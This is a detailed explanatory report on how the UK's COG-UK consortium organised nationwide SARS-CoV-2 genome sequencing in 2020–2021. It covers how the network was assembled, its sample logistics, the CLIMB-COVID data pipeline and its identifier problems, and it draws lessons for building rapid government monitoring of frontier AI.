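# The COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium and what it shows about building rapid monitoring of AI

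## What was COG-UK, and what can a virus's genome tell a government?

The COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium (COG-UK) was a largely state-funded network that read the genetic code of coronavirus samples from across the United Kingdom. It started in March 2020, as the country entered its first lockdown, and closed in March 2023. Its 21 partners were 16 academic institutions (nearly all universities), the four public health agencies of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genome research centre near Cambridge. Marjanovic, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Genomics UK (COG-UK) Consortium*, an evaluation the consortium commissioned from the research institute RAND Europe, also count 79 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and other organisations that collaborated with it. After a year, the University of Oxford's Big Data Institute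 put the number of contributors at over 600. Sharon Peacock, a microbiologist at the University of Cambridge, led the consortium. Its purpose, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *COVID-19 Genomics UK (COG-UK) Consortium*, was to give hospitals, regional NHS centres and the government large-scale sequencing to combine with clinical and epidemiological information when making decisions. By the end of 2020 it had produced 49% of the world's coronavirus genome sequences, according to *A phylogenetics and variant calling pipeline to support SARS-CoV-2 genomic epidemiology*.

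### Mutations and the family tree

A genome is the complete genetic code of an organism or a virus. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is a molecule called RNA, made of a string of about 30,000 chemical units. Biologists write these units as the letters A, C, G and U. Genome sequencing means reading all the letters in order from a patient's sample.

A virus multiplies by copying its genome inside the cells it infects. Occasionally a copy contains a wrong letter, called a mutation, which later copies inherit. SARS-CoV-2 gains about two mutations a month, according to the University of Cambridge's *Hunting for COVID-19 variants*. This is roughly half the rate of influenza. *Detecting SARS-CoV-2 variants with SNP genotyping* suggests that the coronavirus's ability to proofread its copies may explain part of the difference.

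Most mutations have little effect on how the virus behaves, but they help scientists trace its descent. If two patients' viruses share five mutations that nobody else's virus has, both probably descend from one virus that already had all five. Software makes this comparison across thousands of genomes and arranges them in a family tree, called a phylogenetic tree. Mutations that many genomes share define the large branches, and mutations found in only a few define the twigs.

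### One chain of infection or two

An invented outbreak shows what this is good for. Suppose five patients on one hospital ward test positive within ten days. A laboratory sequences all five viruses and finds that they match everywhere except at seven places in the code:

| Patient | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Place 6 | Place 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
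| Ahmed | U | G | C | A | A | G | C |
| Beth | U | G | C | A | A | G | C |
| Carl | U | G | C | A | A | G | U |
| Dora | C | A | U | G | C | U | C |
| Ewan | C | A | U | G | C | U | C |

Ahmed and Beth have identical viruses. Carl's differs from theirs by one letter, about what two weeks of spread would produce. Dora's and Ewan's viruses match each other but differ from Ahmed's by six letters. Once two lines of infection split from a common ancestor, each gains about two mutations a month, so the difference between them grows by about four letters a month. Six differences therefore suggest a split about six weeks ago. Ten days on a ward is too short to produce that many, so the virus almost certainly came in twice.

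If the hospital's infection control team knew only that there were five cases on one ward, it would have good reason to look for a single source. The genomes let the team ask what Ahmed, Beth and Carl had in common, and separately where Dora and Ewan might have caught the virus.

Investigators have relied on the same comparison in real outbreaks. *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) outbreak on an in-patient medical unit* describes a hospital cluster in which investigators sequenced 15 cases and found that one staff member's infection was unrelated to the outbreak. They also found that a patient they had first linked to an outbreak in a care facility was part of the ward's outbreak. *Nosocomial Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 in a "Non-COVID-19" Hospital Ward* reports a larger outbreak, in which investigators used genomes to trace 48 infections among staff and patients to a single introduction of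 the virus.

Genomes are much better at ruling out a link between two infections than at proving one. The virus mutates slowly, and one infection often leads to the next within a week, so the virus commonly passes from person to person without changing. In a rural outbreak of the Alpha variant (a fast-spreading form of the virus first identified in England in late 2020), researchers compared genomes with detailed contact tracing. *Comprehensive contact tracing during an outbreak of alpha-variant SARS-CoV-2* reports that 81 of the 121 usable genomes were identical to the first patient's, and that the virus could go through as many as five transmissions without a mutation. In the invented ward, then, the genomes cannot show whether Ahmed infected Beth, Beth infected Ahmed, or a nurse whom nobody tested infected both. *A2B-COVID*, which presents a tool for checking possible transmissions in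 hospitals, also notes that a match does not prove two people belong to the same outbreak, since a common version of the virus may be spreading throughout the town.

### Lineages and variants of concern

For a whole country the interesting unit is larger than a ward. A lineage is a branch of the virus's family tree whose members share a set of mutations. Most researchers name coronavirus lineages with the Pango system, which dates from 2020. Colquhoun, Hinrichs and colleagues (2026), in *A generalized lineage nomenclature for viral genomic epidemiology*, set out four conditions for naming a new one:

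- It differs from its parent lineage by at least one mutation.
- It matters to the epidemic in some way, for instance because it has reached a new region and spread there, or is growing faster than its rivals.
- There is evidence that it is passing between people in the community.
- There are enough good-quality genomes to judge the other three.

Lineage names show ancestry. B.1.1.7, the technical name of the Alpha variant, is the seventh named branch of B.1.1, which is the first named branch of B.1. The names don't indicate how dangerous a lineage is, and most lineages are of no special interest outside the field. Volunteers have now named thousands of them from more than 17 million shared genomes. *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* identified 328 lineages in England alone between September 2020 and June 2021.

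Very few of these became a variant of concern, a lineage that officials judge to spread faster, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Peacock sums up what scientists look for with the mnemonic TILT: transmissibility, immunity, lethality and testing, the last because a mutation can make a diagnostic test miss the virus. The UK used a two-step procedure. Officials first labelled a worrying lineage a "variant under investigation". After a risk assessment with an expert committee they could raise it to a variant of concern, as the UK government's *Variants of Concern VOC Technical Briefing 6* (2021) explains. In July 2021 the UK list had four variants of concern and ten under investigation, according to UKHSA's *What do we know about the new COVID-19 variants?* (2021). (UKHSA is the UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England that year.)

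The threshold for calling a lineage a "variant of concern" is a matter of judgement, and it has changed. In 2021, greater transmissibility could be enough for the UK label. Under the current definition on the World Health Organization's tracking page, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data*, faster spread alone makes a lineage only a "variant of interest". To be of concern, it must also worsen disease, seriously strain health services or substantially reduce vaccines' protection against severe illness.

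Officials need judgement because they can rarely tell from the genome alone whether a lineage is dangerous. A lineage can grow because its mutations help it, or by chance. In the summer of 2020 a variant first detected in Spain became the most common one in the UK, and scientists worried that it was more transmissible. Detailed analysis indicated that holidaymakers had probably carried it home. It was also possible to mistake a real advantage for chance. A lineage called B.1 took over worldwide in early 2020, and for several months nobody could tell whether it had an advantage or had just arrived early. Laboratory work then showed that one of its mutations made the virus more infectious.

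Scientists faced both kinds of uncertainty in the spring of 2021, when two related variants reached the UK from India. They at first considered Kappa the bigger threat, because most of the imported cases were Kappa and it had a mutation similar to one already known to help the virus evade antibodies. But the other variant, Delta, outgrew it and became dominant around the world. The UK government's *Chapter 1*, part of an official review of the science of the pandemic, concludes more generally that large-scale sequencing was not sufficient for a meaningful risk assessment until scientists combined it with laboratory experiments and data on how ill people became. A government can learn early from genomes that the virus has changed and measure how far the change has spread, but it needs other evidence to judge whether the change matters.

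### Tests, pillars and advisers

A diagnostic test gives less information about a virus than sequencing does. The standard test during the pandemic was PCR (polymerase chain reaction). A laboratory converts the virus's RNA into DNA and adds primers, short pieces of synthetic DNA that attach on either side of a chosen stretch of the code. It then repeatedly heats and cools the mixture, which makes many copies of that stretch. In the most common version, a fluorescent dye lights up as the copies accumulate, and the sooner it glows, the more virus was in the sample. The result shows whether the virus is present and roughly how much there is, but normally not whether it is a variant such as Alpha or Delta.

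Sequencing starts from a positive sample and reads nearly all of the virus's genome, so it can pick up a mutation that nobody was looking for. UKHSA said the laboratory work and analysis took five to ten days. Rapid follow-up tests could identify a specific variant within 48 hours, but only once scientists knew which mutations to look for.

COG-UK needed positive samples, so whose viruses it could sequence depended on how testing was organised. The government divided its testing programme into "pillars". *COVID-19 testing data* (2020), a guide from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), defines the two most relevant here. Pillar 1 was swab testing in NHS hospitals and public health laboratories, for patients with a clinical need and for health and care workers. Pillar 2 was swab testing for the wider population, through routes such as drive-through sites and posted kits. (Pillars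 3 and 4 covered antibody tests and research surveys.) Pillar 1 samples came largely from hospital patients and the people looking after them, so a lineage spreading among healthy young adults would show up mainly in Pillar 2.

Most Pillar 2 swabs went to the Lighthouse Labs, a network of very large laboratories that the government set up to test them. The first three opened in April 2020 in Milton Keynes, Alderley Park and Glasgow, and a fourth followed in Cambridge in May. The last, in Leamington Spa, joined in June 2021, according to the UK government's *PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2 in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023). The Sanger Institute, a member of COG-UK, sequenced some of the samples from these laboratories. Between September 2020 and June 2021 it sequenced 281,178 genomes from England, about 7% of the positive Pillar 2 tests there. The share was 5% in the winter, when cases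 were very high, and 38% by early summer.

The first official users of the results were Public Health England (later UKHSA), Public Health Scotland, Public Health Wales and Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency. Each is responsible for disease control in its own nation, including investigating outbreaks and tracing contacts. COG-UK also sent findings relevant to national policy to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives ministers scientific advice during a crisis. It had sent SAGE 18 reports by the end of July 2021. Ministers, rather than SAGE or COG-UK, made the decisions about lockdowns and borders, and they also had to weigh the economic and social harm.

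### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI monitoring means repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do, how they behave and what harm they cause, with the results reported to people who can act on them. The measurements have to be repeated because the systems keep changing, and a test of last year's model is of limited use today. Private companies build most frontier models and decide when to release them, so officials can easily learn of a new ability or kind of harm only after it has reached the public. Health officials had a similar problem with the coronavirus, which mutated without warning and could spread for weeks before anyone saw the effect in hospitals. In both cases governments have to notice fast changes that they don't produce, which is why people look to pandemic surveillance as an example.

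## How was a national network assembled within weeks?

On 4 March 2020 Sharon Peacock emailed five colleagues asking them to help her set up a UK sequencing consortium. Four weeks later, on 1 April, the consortium had about £20 million in funding and support, and its laboratories had sequenced hundreds of viruses. Peacock thinks it would normally take a year or more to get four public health agencies, the NHS and researchers from many institutions to agree on something like this.

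### From an email to a grant

In the Medical Xpress interview *Coronavirus variant hunter discusses work* (2021), Peacock dates the idea to late February. She expected the virus to develop troublesome mutations and realised the UK would need to be able to sequence it nationwide.

A week after her email, on Wednesday 11 March, about 20 people met at the Wellcome Trust's building in London. They included clinical virologists, epidemiologists, immunologists, and specialists in human and pathogen genomes. They worked through each step from a patient's swab to a finished genome. They also debated whether to sequence in one large centre, many regional ones, or both, and settled on both, with university and public health laboratories around the country working alongside the Sanger Institute. By the end of the day they had also agreed how to run the consortium and what a funding proposal should contain,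 according to Lab News' *Sharon Peacock and the COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium (COG-UK)* (2021).

The proposal went to Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Accounts of the date differ slightly, but by all of them the group wrote its plan in less than a week. Peacock told her interviewer that it was on his desk by Sunday 15 March, while the consortium's first report gives 16 March. In *Genomic surveillance in the time of COVID-19*, an article for the state research funder UK Research and Innovation, she says it took three days from the meeting, which would make it Saturday 14 March.

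Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, had a "COVID-19 fighting fund" for this kind of work, and they supported the proposal after reviewing it. Mike Stratton, the director of the Sanger Institute, agreed to Peacock's request for help with large-scale sequencing. The funding started on 1 April, so more than half of the four weeks passed after the scientists had submitted their proposal. The laboratories started work before the money arrived.

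### The first weekly report

COG-UK launched publicly and completed its first report for the government on 23 March, the day the prime minister announced the first lockdown. COG-UK's *Weekly Report #1* (2020) lists sequencing centres and analysis groups in 13 cities across all four UK nations. About 30 Sanger Institute staff were working at a national hub that the institute ran with the University of Cambridge.

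By 20 March seven of the centres had produced 260 complete genomes, which the analysts sorted into 12 lineages. They concluded that the virus had entered the UK many times, mainly from places with large epidemics and a lot of travel to Britain, such as Italy. Some patients had no known contact with anyone from abroad, so several lineages were probably already spreading inside the country. The analysts thought the true number of introductions was much higher than the 260 genomes could show, and warned that a cluster of similar genomes might mean either local spread or several travellers returning from the same place.

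SAGE discussed the report on 31 March, according to its UK government page. The country had by then been in lockdown for a week, so the findings came too late to help keep the first wave out. They were more useful as evidence of how the virus had arrived, which would matter for later decisions about borders.

According to the report, COG-UK generated more genomes in 11 days than any country except China had reported in the whole epidemic. The total is impressive, but the "11 days" probably makes the consortium look faster than it was. Peacock said later that many laboratories had started sequencing before COG-UK existed, because they had the machines and knew how to use them. Some of the 260 genomes may well have come from that earlier work.

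To organise the rest, the consortium set up five working groups:

- **Sample collection** looked for ways to obtain samples from NHS and public health laboratories.
- **Methodology** shared and standardised the procedures for preparing samples and sequencing them.
- **Metadata** worked on linking each genome to clinical and other information about the patient.
- **Analysis** used family trees and other computational methods to infer how the epidemic was spreading.
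- **Report writing** turned the results into weekly reports for the NHS, the public health agencies and the government.

Only the methodology group dealt with sequencing. The groups for samples and metadata were necessary because hospitals and public health agencies, not COG-UK, held the swabs and patient records. By 23 March the consortium had agreed on a common naming system for samples and was pooling its genomes on an existing computing platform. It still lacked access to electronic health records, and the report calls getting that access the crucial next step. Without the records, the analysts couldn't reconstruct the early spread in detail or check whether some lineages made people more ill.

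### Whose idea was it?

There are two accounts of how COG-UK began. One presents it as Peacock's initiative. The University of Cambridge's *Generating pathogen genomes for public health benefit* credits her with seeing the need in late February and says she "initiated and led" the consortium's development from early March. The story is similar in the 2021 interview, where Vallance first appears as the recipient of the proposal.

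Peacock gave a different account to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sharon Peacock* (2025), she wrote that the effort "arose from a request" by the chief scientific adviser. She talked with him in late February and early March, then formed the group of experts that wrote the plan.

Both accounts could be true. Peacock may have seen the need and raised it with Vallance, who then asked her for a plan, or he may have asked first. Her witness statement is good evidence that there was a request of some kind, because she signed it under a formal declaration of truth and in it gives up some of the credit that her university claims for her. However, she made it five years after the events. The Cambridge document is a submission to the national exercise that grades universities' research, so the university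 had a reason to stress her part. Marjanovic and colleagues, who interviewed people involved with the consortium in 2021, give a version closer to Cambridge's, in which leaders came up with the idea and argued for it, and the chief scientific adviser helped convince others in government that it needed money.

Whether Vallance asked for the proposal matters to anyone who wants to copy COG-UK. If he did, it went to someone who already wanted it and had a fund to pay for it. Unsolicited offers could find less support. Early in the pandemic, several academic groups and companies offered to help Public Health England (PHE) with testing. Vallance (2025), in *Fifth Witness Statement of Lord Vallance of Balham*, told the Inquiry that he passed such offers on, and that it was then up to PHE or the leaders of the testing system what to do with them. He added that extra laboratories were of limited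 help unless somebody could connect them to the wider system.

### What already existed

Peacock was unusually well placed to make that kind of connection. Since April 2019 she had been on secondment from Cambridge to PHE as director of its National Infection Service. When PHE activated its emergency plan in January 2020, she became its liaison with the Department of Health and Social Care. Her small team sat in on meetings of both organisations and sent PHE's incident centre a daily list of the most urgent issues. HDR UK's launch announcement, *Health data scientists help launch national effort*, names her as director of both the infection service and the consortium. She returned to Cambridge in April to run COG-UK and gave up the PHE post at the end of June.

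She had also spent a decade collecting evidence that sequencing was useful outside research. In 2012 her team used it to investigate an outbreak of MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, in a neonatal intensive care unit. In a later study they sequenced MRSA from 1,465 people whom nobody had linked to an outbreak. By combining the genomes with patient information, they found 173 outbreaks involving 598 of the people. This was a good argument for routine sequencing, since investigators who waited until they suspected an outbreak would have missed most of these.

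Some of this work had already become a public service. In 2013 Peacock chaired a group that advised the 100,000 Genomes Project, a national sequencing programme, on infectious diseases. The group recommended sequencing tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, and proposed a network of pathogen sequencing laboratories. PHE launched a tuberculosis service in 2017, and in 2019 it sequenced the bacteria from 2,635 people. Doctors used the results to choose drugs, and public health teams used them to find clusters. Scotland had a smaller service for four groups of bacteria, which cost £80,000 a year and could handle up to 2,500 sequences, according to Matthew Holden of Public Health Scotland in the Scottish Parliament's *COVID-19 surveillance* (2022).

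The methods for sequencing viruses came largely from epidemics abroad. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, scientists sequenced about 1,500 viral genomes, more than anyone had previously sequenced during an epidemic to track its spread. Ian Goodfellow, a Cambridge virologist who joined COG-UK, had worked on that outbreak. The ARTIC network, a group of researchers who developed ways to sequence viruses in the field, built on experience with Ebola and Zika. Their method copies a virus's genome in many short, overlapping pieces, so that a laboratory can read it even when a sample contains little virus. They published a version for the new coronavirus in January 2020, well before Peacock sent her email, so COG-UK's laboratories had a working method from the first day.

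Universities, hospitals and public health laboratories around the country also owned sequencers, although nobody had a list of them. COG-UK let each laboratory use the instruments it already knew, which avoided a long round of buying and retraining. Peacock describes the approach as "pace over perfection".

The UK had no equivalent of COG-UK before the pandemic. The tuberculosis service worked on a few thousand samples a year, and the Ebola genomes had taken about two years. *CLIMB-COVID*, a paper on the consortium's computing platform, notes that public health agencies were increasingly using genomes to study outbreaks in retrospect, but had yet to realise the full benefits of using them during the response. COG-UK had to use them during the response to a new virus, across a whole country.

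### Obstacles

Some scientists doubted that the project was worth doing. The coronavirus mutates slowly, so they worried that the laboratories would sequence almost the same virus again and again. Their case was reasonable, and the decision to go ahead in March 2020 was a gamble. Peacock admits that the project could have been a waste of time. She and her colleagues hadn't foreseen how many people would catch the virus. By February 2021 there had been about 100 million known cases worldwide, and each infection gave the virus another chance to mutate.

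Some of the doubters had influence over funding, and Marjanovic and colleagues found that COG-UK had to overcome this scepticism to secure both its first funding and later grants. Support from prominent individuals and early useful results helped. Peacock told the Scottish Parliament that decision makers took time to see the value of sequencing, and that its value became clear only when more transmissible variants arrived.

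Getting samples was a more practical problem. Bowers (2021), in *Going Viral*, describes this as the first new challenge for the Sanger Institute, where she was head of policy. The institute could sequence thousands of genomes a month, but it didn't treat or test patients. Once the Lighthouse Labs were running, the institute took leftover material from their test plates and used robots to pick out positive samples among thousands of negatives. Hospital samples were harder to organise because each hospital sent its swabs to a local laboratory. By early 2021, COG-UK was collecting from about 90 of these laboratories.

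A worldwide shortage of sequencing materials also slowed the work in the first months, as did getting ethics approvals, transporting samples and bringing new sites into the network. Each institution had its own rules, and COG-UK had to find arrangements that fitted all of them.

COG-UK struggled early on to recruit enough administrative, operational and logistics staff, which delayed some contracts and policies. Administration was harder still because the consortium wasn't a legal entity, so the University of Cambridge had to hold the grant and make the agreements with the other partners. Scientists were easier to find. Most members were volunteers, and their universities generally went on paying them without charging COG-UK for their time. This saved a lot of money and negotiation, but depended on people being willing to put aside their normal work.

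These problems show in the early results. In April 2020, an average of 20 days passed between collecting a sample and uploading its genome. This was quick enough to study how the virus had entered the country, but too slow to help a hospital stop an outbreak on a ward. COG-UK had assembled its network in weeks, but speeding it up took much longer.

### The emergency and the decade before it

The emergency seems to be the main reason agreement came quickly. It gave 20 busy specialists a reason to meet at a week's notice, gave Vallance and Whitty a fund they could spend quickly, and led universities to lend their staff and facilities. Before the emergency, the same people had made slower progress. Peacock's group proposed a network of pathogen laboratories in 2013, yet she says that COG-UK was the first time the four public health agencies had systematically shared genomic information.

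But the UK could not have trained hundreds of specialists or developed a sequencing method in four weeks, however urgent the need. In diagnostic testing, it faced the same emergency with less in place. Vallance told the Inquiry that at the start of 2020 the country had no testing and tracing infrastructure that it could scale up. Officials had to reserve the limited number of tests mainly for hospitals. Peacock said that she knew of no national plan for testing in a pandemic, and that people wrongly assumed PHE's laboratories could meet all of England's needs.

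The comparison is a little unfair to the people who ran testing. A test is only useful if the patient gets the result quickly, and the testing system had to handle huge numbers of people from the start, whereas COG-UK could learn something from its first few hundred samples. Even so, the comparison suggests that scientists wouldn't have sequenced 260 genomes by 20 March without the people, machines and methods already in place from the previous decade.

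The United States faced the same emergency and had plenty of sequencing experience. Since 2013, a network run by its Food and Drug Administration had sequenced nearly 500,000 samples of foodborne bacteria. Yet a year into the pandemic the US was well behind the UK in coronavirus sequencing, and an American journalist, quoted indirectly by the University of Cambridge, was "astonished – almost angry" about it. The country's size and fragmented health system are among many possible reasons, but the US case makes it doubtful that laboratories and urgency were enough on their own. The UK also had a scientist with posts in both a university and the public health service, and her plan had the support of an adviser who was close to ministers and could help pay for it. Marjanovic and colleagues could not observe how the UK would have done without COG-UK, so the effect of each factor can't be measured.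 The preparation probably mattered most for the sequencing in March, while the emergency and these personal connections mattered most for turning separate laboratories into a national network.

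## How did a swab become a genome that officials could use?

COG-UK's laboratories could each sequence in their own way, but they all had to upload their genomes to a shared computing platform called CLIMB-COVID. The average time from taking a sample to uploading its genome fell from 20 days in April 2020 to six in June 2021. The public health agencies then matched the genomes to patients, which was the hardest part of the process.

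### From the swab to the sequencer

A laboratory in or near the hospital would have tested the swab from Dora, one of the five patients on the invented ward, under Pillar 1. After a positive result, staff gave the leftover sample a COG-UK identifier, made of a site code and a string of letters and numbers. HDR UK's *How do we collect, store and manage data about people's SARS-CoV-2 samples?* (2021) gives COG-4A996 as an example. The sample, its genome and the facts about it then carried this code, so the people who sequenced and analysed Dora's virus didn't need her name. The laboratory also passed on when and where it got the sample, her age and sex, and the first part of her postcode. Hospitals could sometimes add whether the person was a patient, a member of staff or a care home resident.

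Dora's sample would then have gone to a nearby NHS or university laboratory for sequencing. If she had instead used a Pillar 2 drive-through test site, a Lighthouse Lab would have tested her swab and sent the rest of the sample to the Sanger Institute. COG-UK used these two tiers because it had to both investigate hospital outbreaks and track lineages across the country. A hospital with an outbreak needs an answer within days, and a local laboratory could produce a genome within 24 to 48 hours of sampling. National tracking is less urgent, but it takes far more genomes than the local laboratories could produce.

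The division wasn't strict. Cambridge sequenced on site the samples from its own hospital and some others from the east of England, and sent the rest to the Sanger Institute. Glasgow had a fast and a slow route within one laboratory. It ran samples from suspected hospital infections on Nanopore machines, which are small and suited to quick results, and all other samples on Illumina machines, according to *Rapid feedback on hospital onset SARS-CoV-2 infections combining epidemiological and sequencing data*.

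The Cambridge team wanted to sequence every positive sample from its laboratory, but some never reached a sequencer. *Genomic epidemiology of COVID-19 in care homes in the east of England* lists three reasons: the hospital sometimes lost or discarded a sample before the team collected it, staff made mistakes when assigning the new codes, and some samples didn't match any record in the hospital's system.

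At the Sanger Institute, the main difficulty was the number of samples. Boxes of plastic plates arrived seven days a week. Each plate had 96 wells, each holding genetic material from one person's swab. The Lighthouse Labs sent electronic lists showing which plates were in each box and which sample was in each well. By November 2020, leftover material from 9 million swabs was in freezers in the campus car parks, and couriers brought another twenty boxes every evening, according to the Sanger Institute's *Sequencing COVID* (2020).

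The Sanger Institute couldn't sequence or keep every sample. Ariani, who led its genomic surveillance operations, describes how it chose in *Large scale genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in the UK* (2021). The institute left out samples in which the PCR test had needed more than 30 rounds of copying to detect the virus, because these contained very little of it. When more samples arrived than it could sequence, it stored the surplus for seven days, then destroyed all but selected samples. By late November 2021 it had sequenced 1,029,853 of the UK's 1,517,114 genomes, about two thirds, according to its *Sequencing COVID* (2021).

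### Many methods, one database

A sequencer reads the virus's 30,000 letters in many shorter fragments, called reads. Software lines these up against a reference genome from early in the pandemic and works out the most likely letter at each position. The result is called a consensus genome.

COG-UK's laboratories used different machines, chemistry and software to produce genomes. This made it easy for laboratories to join, but it also meant that the genomes arrived with different kinds of errors. The platform's builders regarded making the genomes comparable as their central problem.

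The platform's builders standardised what the laboratories handed over. Every site uploaded the same two files for each sample, one with the consensus genome and one with the lined-up reads used to build it. Sites also sent a spreadsheet of metadata (facts attached to a genome, such as when and where the sample was taken). The second file contained only reads that matched the virus, so the platform avoided storing fragments of the patient's own DNA. The builders gave sites with little computing expertise software that turned the output of the ARTIC sequencing method into the right files.

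The files went to the Cloud Infrastructure for Microbial Bioinformatics (CLIMB), a computing facility that microbiologists had used since 2014. Several universities ran it with money from the Medical Research Council, and more than 300 research groups had worked on it before the pandemic. CLIMB-COVID was an area within it that only consortium members could enter. The first genomes arrived within three days of the builders starting CLIMB-COVID's first virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware). COG-UK's *Upload instructions* (2020) first appeared on 17 March, six days after the planning meeting in London.

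CLIMB had a political advantage as well as a head start, because it didn't belong to any one nation or public health agency. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could pool their data without handing it to an English body. CLIMB's builders thought this neutrality made cooperation between the four countries possible. They worked at the universities that ran it, so they weren't impartial, but it is hard to see how any of the four countries' agencies could have built an equally acceptable platform in a few days.

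### What the laboratories had to report

A genome with no date or place is of little use for tracking an epidemic. Experts had already drawn up long lists of desirable metadata, but busy laboratories often couldn't collect it all. The builders therefore required very little:

| Information | Required? | Who could see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COG-UK identifier | Yes | Public |
| Date of collection | Yes, or the date a laboratory received the sample | Public |
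| Country within the UK | Yes | Public |
| County | Strongly recommended | Consortium |
| Whether the sample was part of random surveillance or an outbreak investigation | Yes | Consortium |

The last item matters because, if a hospital sequences forty samples from one outbreak, the lineage behind it will look much more common in that area than it is. Analysts have to leave such samples out when they estimate how common a lineage is.

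Laboratories could add many optional fields, and the database checked entries as they came in. According to CLIMB-COVID's log of changes, for instance, it rejected any sample collected after its date of receipt and prompted the user to check whether they had swapped the two dates. Marjanovic and colleagues found that the consortium also did not authorise payment for sequencing until a laboratory had uploaded its data.

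### The daily check and the family tree

Every afternoon, members received an automated message listing genomes without metadata and metadata without a genome, so that they could fix the problems before the next processing run. The run started at about six every morning, including weekends. It took around five hours for a typical batch of 3,000 samples, according to COG-UK's *When is metadata and sequence data processed on CLIMB?* (2020). The consortium based its weekly reports on the data as it stood after Friday's run.

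The software first checked that the files were intact and measured their quality. A genome had to meet a lenient standard before members could use it at all and, initially, a stricter one before it could be published. The thresholds varied by type of sequencer because each type makes different mistakes. The next program compared each genome with the reference, listed its mutations and assigned it to a lineage. It discarded genomes in which more than 5% of the letters were unknown. When scientists defined new lineages, it reclassified all the old genomes.

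Finally, the analysts placed the genomes on a family tree with others from around the world. This step became a serious bottleneck because, with the usual methods, doubling the number of genomes more than quadruples the time it takes to build a tree. By January 2021 the software was having trouble finishing. The analysts restricted the tree to genomes from the last six months, then the last 100 days, and eventually the last 30 days plus a background sample. Even then, a full rebuild took more than two days. They solved the problem by adding new genomes to the existing tree every day and rebuilding it only when it became unwieldy or gained errors. They also separated the tree from the earlier steps, so that members could get their lineages and mutations without waiting for it.

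Few hospital staff or local officials can interpret a tree with hundreds of thousands of branches, so the software gave each UK genome a short text label that they could sort in a spreadsheet. The label showed which introduction into the country the genome descended from and its position on that introduction's branch. Dora and Ewan would have had matching labels, and Ahmed a different one. According to *A phylogenetics and variant calling pipeline to support SARS-CoV-2 genomic epidemiology*, the labels were hugely beneficial to the public health agencies. Members could also enter a list of identifiers into a program called Civet, which produced a report showing the cluster's closest relatives, a timeline and maps.

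### Back to the patient, and out to the public

COG-UK had three levels of data access. Anyone could use public data. Members could see consortium data, such as the county, but had to analyse it on CLIMB-COVID or inside a public health agency. Restricted data required approval from both COG-UK's steering group and the agencies, and could be used only for the approved purpose (COG-UK, 2020). Even with names removed, a date and a place together can sometimes identify a patient.

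The sample number that Dora's hospital used was restricted because it could lead back to her. The hospital's laboratory could upload the number and sign an agreement to share it only with its nation's public health agency. The agency could then look up the number in its records and connect the genome to what it knew about Dora. It could also send non-identifying details back to COG-UK, such as whether two samples came from the same person. Peacock told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the consortium held no information that could identify patients. By mid-2021 the agencies could link most of the samples to their records.

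Some investigators needed to see confidential information next to the tree. The Centre for Genomic Pathogen Surveillance, which developed the consortium's interactive map and tree viewer, made versions that could run inside the private networks of the NHS and the agencies. Staff could then work with details such as care home names without sending them to an outside website.

The last step was to publish the genomes. COG-UK submitted them to GISAID, the database that most public health laboratories already used for influenza, and to the European Nucleotide Archive. It also offered the genomes, a reduced table of metadata and the latest tree for download. Once a laboratory had opted in, its genomes were submitted to GISAID automatically after a delay. The delay was seven days in March 2021, though another set of COG-UK instructions gives three.

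### The missing identifier

The procedure for linking genomes to patients was a workaround. The builders had wanted a single identifier for each sample and each patient that every organisation could use, but they couldn't get one. They describe this as one of the largest obstacles to their work.

COG-UK's guidance for laboratories, *Providing metadata* (2020), said it was "usually not possible" to identify a patient with one shareable code. It also warned that a hospital's sample number might count as personally identifiable, and that the rules differed between nations and even between health boards. It asked laboratories to record an agency's or hospital's number if they had permission. Without that number, the sample would probably never be linked to its source.

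Suppose Dora tested positive in hospital and again a week later at a drive-through site. Two laboratories would give her samples unrelated codes and upload two nearly identical genomes. To an analyst, these would look like two infected people, one of whom might have infected the other. If the same laboratory had handled both samples, it could have entered the first sample's code as a temporary identifier for her. Otherwise, the analyst would have to rely on an agency to spot the duplicate.

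Location data caused similar trouble. The builders wanted at least the first half of the postcode, but security assessments and contracts took time, so they began with the county. A county can contain more than a million people, which makes it a poor guide to where an outbreak is. By January 2021 testing laboratories were supplying the first half of the postcode. Laboratories also wrote place names differently, and analysts had to clean them up. The analysts later recommended that any future system make users choose from a fixed list wherever possible, instead of typing free text.

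Even the public health agencies, which were allowed to see patient records, sometimes lacked the data they needed. Marjanovic and colleagues found that limited access to patient metadata sometimes made it harder to decide which areas to sample, or to see how outbreaks were related to travel and vaccination. *Chapter 4* of the official review of the pandemic's science describes sharing and linking data between organisations as among the hardest and most frequent challenges of the whole response, not just of genomics.

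The builders had a working database within days, but they had no authority to decide which identifiers hospitals and agencies could share, and better software would not have solved that problem. They concluded that the next pandemic would require a standard way of creating shareable identifiers, with a legal framework behind it. A government could set this up much more easily before an emergency than during one.

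### How fast was it?

COG-UK's weekly sequencing capacity grew from 5,000 samples to 30,000 between April 2020 and July 2021. Marjanovic and colleagues took this figure and the average turnaround times from the consortium's own records, which they did not audit. The Sanger Institute's figures show a similar improvement:

| Date | Samples per week | Turnaround in days | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
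| April 2020 | 600 | 26 | 30% |
| September 2020 | 3,000 | 19 | 25% |
| January 2021 | 7,000 | 19 | 20% |
| September 2021 | 40,000 | 5 | 15% |

Between September 2020 and January 2021, the institute more than doubled the number of samples it processed per week, but turnaround stayed at 19 days. The delay came at a bad time, because the Alpha variant was spreading. Turnaround became much faster during 2021, when the institute was also handling many more samples.

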